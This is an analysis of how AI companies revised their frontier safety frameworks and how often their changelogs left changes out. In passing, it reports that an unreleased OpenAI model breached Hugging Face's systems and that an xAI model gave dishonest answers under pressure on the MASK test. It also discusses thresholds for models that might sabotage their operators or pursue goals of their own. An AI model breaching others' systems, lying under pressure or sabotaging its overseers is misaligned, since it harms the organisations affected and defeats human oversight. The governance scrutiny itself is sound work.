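| | 3.0 to 3.4 | February 24 to July 8, 2026 | Complete rewrite, then four smaller revisions |
| OpenAI | Beta | December 18, 2023 | First Preparedness Framework |
| | 2 | April 15, 2025 | New risk categories; clause about rivals; weaker line on outside access |
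| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | First FSF |
| | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Recommended security levels; approach to models that might deceive their operators |
| | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; "2x" dropped from a research threshold |
| | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Eleven new commitments; ten others strengthened and six weakened |
| Meta | 1.1 | February 3, 2025 | Earliest version on the list |
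| | 2 | April 7, 2026 | "Do not release" becomes "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Microsoft | 1 | February 8, 2025 | First framework |
| | 2026 | February 2026 | Yearly review instead of twice-yearly |
| Naver | 2024 | June 17, 2024 | First framework |
| | 2.0 | July 7, 2026 | Quarterly testing goal dropped |
| xAI | Drafts | February 10 and 20, 2025 | First drafts |
| | August 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Weaker line on outside testing of safeguards |
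| | December 2025 | December 30, 2025 | New title; few changes of substance |
| | June 2026 | June 30, 2026 | Numerical limit on dishonesty dropped |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each published only one version. All seven companies in the table except OpenAI published a revision between January and July 2026.

Not every change came with a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 with another under the same number, deleting the words "match or" from the sentence defining which models the framework covered. The framework therefore no longer covered a model that equalled the best existing models without surpassing them.

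The companies attributed some changes to experience and others to competitors or new laws. They gave no reason for several of the most important changes.

### Changes based on experience

Anthropic based several of its October 2024 changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on its first year of using it. It concluded from its compliance review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking whether it was following them.

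OpenAI also cited experience when it replaced its trial framework. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. Version 2 dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in OpenAI's day-to-day work.

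Version 2 also removed the old limit on releases. OpenAI can now release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff list the plausible ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, choose a safeguard for each, and measure how well it works. This has an advantage over a single rating, because monitoring accounts or vetting customers can make a release safer without changing what the model can do in a test. But outsiders can no longer compare a published rating with a fixed limit, because "sufficiently" doesn't set one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new requirements as stronger. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disagreed with what he saw as the framework's central assumption, that ordinary layers of safeguards would be enough for High-level threats and probably for Critical ones.

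OpenAI also raised some thresholds and lowered others. In the beta, a model could reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was Critical, it described the model as able to do this across many well-protected systems. Astra might not have met the beta's wording, although under both versions a model can also reach Critical through new kinds of attack.

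In biology, however, OpenAI raised one threshold. The beta rated a model as high risk if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI considered this a "leading indicator" of catastrophic threats to come. Version 2 counts help with a new threat only if the threat is "highly dangerous", so a model that helped an expert design a mild new pathogen would no longer meet the threshold.

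OpenAI also changed its list of risks. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. It removed persuasion, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made previously mandatory disinformation tests voluntary. Unlike the nuclear decision, which rests on a practical obstacle, the persuasion decision rests mainly on a definition that OpenAI wrote for the same version of the framework.

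The clearest case of experience prompting a revision is OpenAI's, which was unfinished when the company needed it. In Version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current framework. It cited the early evidence about Astra and a separate security incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in that incident, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

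OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring and security by then, but it still judged Astra under the April 2025 version of its framework, and it does not appear to have published a version 3 by early December 2026. This did not break a promise, because OpenAI had said only that it "expected" to update the framework. However, it had expected to revise the rules for Critical models first, and it had to apply them unrevised to the most dangerous model it had built.

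### Clauses about competitors

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements for the relevant type of risk if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

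These conditions are stricter than the summary criticized in the press, in which OpenAI wrote only that it "may adjust" its requirements. But the requirement to remain more protective than the rival is still a weak limit. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its filter's rate to 70% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall danger would then limit OpenAI, and it could argue that it met this condition because anyone its filter blocked would use the rival's model instead.

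That argument might be correct for each company on its own. But if a third company reasoned the same way, people who wanted dangerous help would have three weak filters to choose from and would no longer depend on one careless company staying in business. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this "risk creep". Stelling and colleagues likewise conclude that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards decline across the industry.

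OpenAI also considers its rivals in ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not apply the four conditions to this judgment. If a rival's release made the group more willing to accept a weaker filter, OpenAI might never have to invoke the clause that requires a public acknowledgment.

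Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. According to Zhu, version 3.0 of the FSF lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on deployment, which version 2.0 did not. Anthropic had broadened its escape clause in October 2024, so all three companies changed their frameworks within a year to take competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI acknowledged that its rivals' updated frameworks had informed its revision, so the companies may have learned from one another. They were also under the same commercial pressure, and readers cannot tell from the texts whether learning or pressure mattered more.

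Such clauses can reasonably be defended, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers and influence over the field without making anyone safer. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for this reason, but a stricter one. It requires a company to lobby for regulation first and to call its own work unsafe. OpenAI has to do neither, though it must admit that it has lowered its safeguards.

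### Changes that followed new laws

In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss how to improve the framework every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so "at least every twelve months". Microsoft explained in its changelog that it changed the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once a year. This requirement gave Microsoft a lower standard to adopt, but did not oblige it to review its framework less often. Staff may still meet more often than the text requires.

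In OpenAI's case, the law had the opposite effect. Thirteen months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its *Frontier Governance Framework* set out risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says this companion document explains how its practices align with the European code and California's law. Anthropic had added tiers for harmful manipulation to its own compliance document that March.

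OpenAI's policy on harmful manipulation covers a risk close to what it had called persuasion, which it had recently decided its main framework did not need to cover. The new policy does not mean that OpenAI brought back the old tests, since a tier in the companion document may lead to different work from a category in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach. But someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had no policy on manipulation.

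### Changes without a stated reason

In the first RSP, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Under the 2024 version, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that were faster or simpler but gave the same level of assurance.

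Suppose a model needs a new filter and the engineers are a month behind. Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic would have to wait, but the 2024 rule would let it release the model to a few vetted customers in the meantime if the two executives judged that this was just as safe. That might be a good solution, but it means Anthropic would no longer have to stop if it found an adequate substitute, and the company itself would judge whether the substitute was adequate.

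Version 2.2 of the RSP still included a commitment to pause. Anthropic would not train models as capable as one that required ASL-3 security until that security was in place, and it would monitor each model during training and pause if necessary. Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment in 2026.

Zhu found no mention of the pause rule's softer wording in Anthropic's account of the 2024 revision. The closest thing to a reason is a general lesson about flexibility. But none of the four shortfalls in Anthropic's review arose because the company had to pause, so they provide little evidence that the pause rule was faulty.

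In March 2025 Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. It also promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Anthropic described the revision as a clarification and did not cite a particular finding. The written policy, the RSP, became more demanding, but the new demands would apply only to future models, so they placed little immediate burden on the company. Within a year, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had reached these thresholds.

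The May 2025 revision, by contrast, changed a requirement that was about to apply. Eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, a footnote removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security.

The footnote does poorly on most of the tests for learning. Anthropic calls the change minor on its policy page and does not say there what prompted it, and Karnofsky explained it only nine months later. Staff had argued about insiders beforehand, but outsiders had not seen that evidence. In the footnote's favour, Anthropic's controls on access to the weights and on data leaving its systems still made theft harder for an insider. But the footnote removed work that was due within days, whereas the March revision had added work for later. The correction may have been right, but Anthropic published almost nothing at the time that would have helped an outsider reach that conclusion.

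OpenAI also gave no explanation for weakening its commitment on outside access. In the beta, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen its testing. Under version 2, it works with outside testers if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this change. In 2026, OpenAI went further than the new wording requires and began hosting outside assessors, but it could stop doing so without breaching the framework.

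### The loss of numbers

Google DeepMind made a seemingly small change to its threshold for AI research in version 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, a model crosses it if it "has been used" to make progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates".

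The "2x" was only an example, but it gave readers an idea of what "substantially" meant. The dates also set the period for comparison. Suppose AI progressed at a pace of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be twice as fast as in the original period but only a third faster than in 2025. Under the new wording, both earlier paces are "historical rates", so staff could choose either comparison.

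The removal of "can" may matter even more. Under the old wording, the company could find that a model had crossed the threshold based on tests showing it could speed up research. The new wording seems to require that someone has already used the model this way and that progress has accelerated. A threshold is meant to ensure that safeguards are ready before the danger arrives, but a model may now cross this one too late for that.

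Taken alone, this change does poorly on the tests for learning. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but this one became vaguer, and Zhu found no explanation for the missing number. The company cited no evidence that the old threshold had failed, and the new wording has no figure to replace it. OpenAI kept a number in its own framework, where one sign of Critical self-improvement is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That weakens one possible defense of Google DeepMind's change, that nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely.

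Other parts of version 3.0 also became less specific. It replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and a promise to update a model's safety case based on red-teaming with a statement that the company "may" update safety cases if it considers this necessary. Zhu counts 17 commitments that version 3.0 weakened or removed and seven that it strengthened. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. The series as a whole therefore looks better than the change to the research threshold does, since a company that only wanted fewer obligations would have had no reason to publish version 3.1.

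Naver, a South Korean internet company, also dropped numbers from its framework. The first version aimed to test systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Version 2.0 replaces this with an assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Naver said it was replacing a single criterion based on performance with separate criteria for context, use and impact. This could suit a company whose products vary widely, but a model that Naver keeps improving after launch no longer has a fixed date for its next test.

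### Meta's "Do not release"

Meta's 2026 revision appears to be the largest loosening. For a model at the high-risk threshold, the instruction changed from "Do not release" in the first framework to "Deploy with mitigations" in the new one. Meta described the change in exactly those terms in its changelog.

The difference is smaller in the full text, because under the old framework, staff were also instructed to reduce the model's risk to a moderate level. Under the new one, Meta may release the model only if it has tested its safeguards and shown that they bring the risk down to that level. It also needs strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. The default has changed from withholding the model to allowing its release under certain conditions, but those conditions are more explicit than before.

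Meta's record on the tests for learning is mixed. The changelog entry describes the change but gives no reason for it and cites no earlier evidence. But Meta did replace the old prohibition with a specific check on the safeguards. The rest of the revision was not one-sided either, since Zhu counts 13 strengthened commitments, 11 weakened ones and 57 additions. Replacing the prohibition is easier to defend than the slogans suggest if Meta runs the model on its own servers. If Meta publishes the weights, as it did with its Llama models, users can remove many of the safeguards, and Meta would find it much harder to show that the safeguards withstand attack.

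### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In June 2026, xAI removed an unusually concrete condition for releasing a model from its framework. The model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false when pressured to do so. xAI also removed its plan to add limits based on other tests. In the new version, xAI says it decides whether each risk is acceptable by applying acceptance criteria with "a margin of security".

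xAI's old limit was very lenient, because a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. Replacing it with a stricter limit or a better test could have been sensible. The criterion xAI adopted instead does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how large the margin must be, so outsiders cannot apply it.

xAI may have been responding to the law. Its new sentence refers to "systemic risk", and OpenAI's companion document, written with the European code in mind, contains a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination". xAI had also renamed its policy the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework two days before California's law took effect in January 2026. But this is an inference from wording and dates. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation for any of xAI's revisions, including the one in August 2025 that weakened its commitment to have outsiders test its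 safeguards. To learn that the limit on dishonesty had gone, a reader would have had to compare the old and new texts.

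## How much of the revision a reader can see

Few people compare two versions of a long policy line by line, so most readers depend on what the company says it changed. In September 2026 Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much those accounts leave out. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, 43 files including some that a company had replaced without changing the version number, and the changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that came with each revision. Zhu then followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions.

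### Announced, partly announced and silent

Zhu counts any statement that the company will do something as a commitment, from "must" down to "may". Zhu treats a sentence such as "we test every model" as equal in strength to "must", because in a policy it describes a standing practice. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording alone does not count. Dropping an item from a list counts if the list began with "including", but not if it began with "for example", because the items were then only illustrations.

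For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta announced its change by writing in its changelog that "Do not release" had become "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft only partly announced that it would review its framework half as often. It wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence", without saying that reviews would become less frequent.

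A change is silent if the account of the revision mentions neither the commitment nor the group of commitments it belongs to. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI added a footnote under which models made by adapting or compressing a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. OpenAI left the footnote out of its twelve-item changelog.

Zhu calculates two rates for each revision. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not.

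Google DeepMind made 32 material changes to its framework between version 2.0 and version 3.0. The company announced 8, partly announced 11 and said nothing about 13.

Strict rate = (11 + 13) / 32 = 75%

Lenient rate = 13 / 32 = 41%

The research threshold that lost its "2x" is one of the 11, because Google DeepMind had announced that it "sharpened" its definitions. The change therefore counts as disclosed under the lenient rate. But a reader who relied on the announcement would expect a more precise threshold, so the strict rate is the fairer measure here.

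Of the eight changes Google DeepMind announced in full, five added commitments and three strengthened existing ones. The 24 changes it announced only partly or not at all included all 17 that weakened or removed a commitment.

### The rates for eight revisions

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies did not announce 118 of them (30%) at all, and they announced another 134 only in part. The lenient reading counts only the first group as silent, while the strict reading counts both, for a total of 252 (64%).

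| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
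| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the companies. Microsoft made so few changes that its strict rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%, a range that overlaps with OpenAI's.

xAI is missing because it published no account of any of its four revisions, which together contained 88 material changes. Counting all of those as silent would raise the overall rates to 71% and 43%. Zhu also left out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked.

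The rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company changes three sentences in one section and mentions only one, counting by sentence gives two omissions, but counting by section might give none. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and treated a section as announced if the company had announced anything in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The count by section suits a reader who only wants to know which parts to reread, but someone who cares about one promise would want the count by sentence.

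Zhu was the only human coder. An AI system based on Anthropic's Claude helped with the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually. After three more runs by the same model, Zhu re-examined every entry where any of them disagreed. The reviews lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because many changes moved from "silent" to "partly announced". The lenient rate is therefore much less certain than its narrow margin of error, 26% to 35%, suggests.

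Two other Claude models coded a small sample. They agreed with Zhu 94% of the time about whether a change was completely silent, but only 76% when they also had to separate announced changes from partly announced ones. By the standard measure of agreement between coders, the second result is too low even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate depends on that distinction, though the models' strict rates on this sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. The models applied Zhu's rules, so they could have repeated any mistake in them. A second person coding the same sample would be a better check, and Zhu has published the materials needed to do this.

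Zhu has no comparable figures for other regulated industries, so the study can't show whether AI companies explain their revisions worse than banks or airlines do.

### Longer accounts and redlines

On the strict reading, companies that published a list of changes did not mention 61% of the changes they made, compared with 70% for companies that described the revision in prose. Zhu tested this gap by assigning the labels "list" and "prose" to the eight revisions in all 56 possible ways. A gap at least as large appeared in 13% of these assignments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

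Length did not help much either. Anthropic published about 14,300 words on version 3.0 of the RSP, but 67% of the changes were silent on the strict reading. The rate of silent changes correlated more strongly with the number of separate items in the account (−0.58) than with its length (−0.24). Zhu takes this as a sign that listing changes matters more than writing at length about them.

The evidence for that is weak. A correlation of this size is unremarkable with only eight revisions, and it shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Microsoft listed six items for 21 changes and OpenAI listed twelve for 42, which is the same ratio, but their strict rates were 86% and 57%. An item such as "adjusting the update cadence" makes a list longer, but readers learn little from it.

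A redline leaves nothing out, so its omission rate is zero by definition. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline contained 15 edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine produced five material changes, of which four were weakenings and one was an addition. Anthropic also published two short written summaries, which together described three of the changes, referred vaguely to a fourth and omitted the fifth.

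But the redline didn't show which edits mattered, and for two of the five changes Anthropic never said whether it had loosened or tightened the rule. Readers can work that out themselves when there are 15 edits, but a redline of a complete rewrite would probably mark almost every line. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it was giving up some commitments, but it did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Nor did it say that the nearest equivalent to its security audit commitments was now in a separate compliance document.

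Redlines also depend on the company treating an edit as a revision. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same version number. Most of the replacements fixed typos or links, and only Meta's, in March 2025, contained material changes.

### Loosening and tightening

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under Zhu's rules, a change counts as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

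The three-quarters figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it isn't the share of all revision that was loosening. If every addition counts as a tightening, only 48% of material changes were loosening. But additions can be trivial, since even a sentence saying that the company "may" do something counts as one. The study also gives every commitment the same weight, so Anthropic's promise to pause counts for no more than Microsoft's schedule for discussing its framework. The study is good evidence that companies usually loosen the promises they revise, but it can't show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

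Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore pointed readers to weakened commitments about as often as to strengthened ones, but they were less likely to state the direction of the change when it was a weakening.

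On the strict reading, much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind's two revisions, in which all 23 weakenings were silent, compared with 6 of 17 strengthenings. Without those revisions, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings in Zhu's figures were silent, a difference that could easily be chance. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though in one the difference was only two percentage points, and four of the eight contain no more than four strengthenings. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, which was more open about its weakenings than its strengthenings.

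### Structural secrecy or decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's term from her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She had expected to find that managers knowingly took a reckless risk. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the records showed that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a patient safety site's summary of her book, lists as one cause of the disaster that knowledge was dispersed into silos. In a large organisation, specialists can each do their own job properly while nobody sees how small departures from the norm add up.

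A changelog could have gaps for the same reason. The security team knows which sentences in the security chapter it changed, and the person who writes the announcement knows the main themes of the revision. Unless someone compares the old and new versions, the changelog will omit smaller changes without anyone deciding to hide them.

The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation separates the formal structure it shows to outsiders from what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this, as did Nils Brunsson later. Such an organisation would publicise a new safeguard and say less about a rule it had relaxed.

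Vaughan's theory of structural secrecy predicts that omissions will be uneven but gives no reason to expect them to favour the company, whereas decoupling predicts that weakenings will be harder to see than strengthenings. Zhu thinks the many partly announced changes fit structural secrecy, and the difference in visibility between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling.

The data are too weak to separate the two. The gap depends heavily on one company and on the distinction that the coders found hardest to draw. Specialisation could also produce the gap without any wish to look good. The team that built a new safeguard usually wants it in the announcement, but there may be nobody who wants the announcement to mention a deleted sentence. Zhu accepts that changelog writers may simply be advocates for the new measures.

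Companies also announced some of their least flattering changes, including OpenAI's clause about rivals and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. A company trying to hide bad news would have hidden those first, although it might have expected journalists to find them anyway. Decoupling is a claim about practice, but Zhu compared one public document with another, so the study contains no direct evidence of what staff did.

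Internal records could show whether Anthropic deliberately left weakenings of the RSP out of its public account. The company's directors presumably receive a summary before they approve a change. If that summary listed weakenings that the public account left out, the company chose not to tell the public about them. If the summary left them out too, the omissions were probably accidental, but the directors would have approved changes they didn't know about.

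The remedy for gaps in changelogs also depends on their cause. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* criticises the legal system's reliance on punishment to control organisations, because this approach rests on the assumption that misconduct is a calculated choice. If changelogs have gaps because nobody compared the texts, threatening fines for concealment will do little unless it also makes someone compare them. If companies choose what to omit, an outsider has to check the changelog.

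### The Midas Project's Watchtower

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, in a tracker called Watchtower. In early 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted several commitments from the transparency hub on its website. Anthropic had made them in 2023 as part of an agreement with the Biden administration. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the deleted commitments included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination.

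Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Even if Anthropic did honour them, the deletion made them harder to enforce, because new visitors to the page would not know they existed.

Stelling and colleagues make the same point about frameworks, noting that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or do the opposite. Zhu's method cannot distinguish these cases, or detect a company that stops following its framework without changing the text.

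Watchtower covers some of this by recording suspected violations as well as edits. Gallagher describes several for the project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI published its 50% limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The limit stayed in the framework until June 2026, so a reader who compared only the texts would have thought it applied throughout.

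GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, led to a dispute over how to interpret OpenAI's safety framework. It was the first model the company classified as High in cybersecurity, and critics said this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release. If OpenAI's reading stands, the rule requires less than those critics thought, without any change to its text.

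The Midas Project also campaigns against what it regards as corner-cutting by AI companies, so it has reason to look for failures. Its cases show that unannounced edits and disputed releases happen, but give little idea of how common they are. Zhu's count is a useful complement because it also includes commitments that were strengthened or left unchanged. Readers can also compare versions themselves. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists all nine versions of the RSP.

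### The case for itemised lists

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment, along with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. California and the European Union already require some explanation when a company revises its framework, but a company can explain a revision's general purpose without identifying the promises it altered. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for those after. Three revisions before and five after are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

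An entry can be short and still tell readers what they need to know about a change. Microsoft could have written, "We now review the framework every twelve months instead of every six, to match the European schedule. This loosens our commitment."

The list for a rewrite such as version 3.0 of the RSP would have 86 entries. This would add modestly to the 14,300 words Anthropic published, but a company could hide an important change among dozens of small ones, so it should put the most consequential changes first. It might also describe a mixed change as a tightening, but printing the old and new wording side by side would let readers judge the direction for themselves.

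A more serious objection is that an itemised list makes every loosening easier to find and therefore more embarrassing. Karnofsky already thought the RSP was hard to correct because people disapproved of any loosening. A complete list could make correcting it harder, particularly if reporters counted the entries marked "looser" and ignored the reasons.

Even so, companies that revise their frameworks in good faith can benefit from publishing a list of changes. They failed to properly announce about half of the changes that strengthened their frameworks, so they are missing credit for that work. They could also use the list to say what they learned from each rule that failed. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be more useful for internal iteration than for outside accountability. Staff who use a framework that way also need to know which rules have changed since the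 last model.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could publish an itemised list of changes with the new version, so that readers could see at once whether it had moved its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

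## Anthropic's 2026 redesign: separate recommendations, goals and risk reports

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on February 24, 2026. It was the largest revision by Zhu's count, and Anthropic's account left out many of the changes. But the company was open about the most important one, which was to drop its promise to have every safeguard it thought a dangerous model needed, regardless of what other companies did.

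Under the old RSP, a single rule specified the safeguards a dangerous model needed, committed Anthropic to having them, and barred the company from going ahead without them. Anthropic now handles these separately. It publishes recommendations for all frontier developers and a shorter list of things it plans to do even if nobody else does. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for some of those plans. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses its models and explains why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks.

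Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one careful developer paused while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. It had firmer evidence that some of the safeguards were out of reach. Its announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

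### Plans and recommendations

The new RSP sets the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry.

| If AI can... | Anthropic plans to... | Every frontier developer should... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
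| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument about well-funded groups, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Plausibly sabotage the company or government that relies on it | Describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
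| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor its development work and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row continuously. The safeguards recommended in the last row would have to stop even the chief executive from misusing the company's models. Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone, so the gap between its plans and its recommendations is widest for the most dangerous models. The company has promised to discuss this gap in its Risk Reports.

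### What Anthropic dropped

The policy's own text created the impression, which Karnofsky acknowledged, that Anthropic had bound itself to pause. On the first page of version 2.2, Anthropic called the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This was a promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready, and version 3.0 removed it.

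Anthropic also gave up defining future ASLs, because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It now asks what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety. It still uses the term ASL for the protections it already has.

The remaining duty to delay is in an appendix on competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own safety measures are at least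 as good as theirs.

Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and that one rival is careless. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no lead and its competitors are not all safe. People worried about AI describe this kind of race most often. The duties also would not apply to a model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist but could not automate AI research.

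The burden of proof has changed too. Under the 2024 rule, doubt about a threshold counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Under the new appendix, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes it will often lack the information to tell. It also promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay for this.

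### How a Risk Report works

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each threat, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets the corresponding recommendation.

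In each report, Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy changes from the safeguards it described in the previous one, list any Roadmap goals it changed or missed, and review decisions it made between reports to use new models internally. If it finds that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

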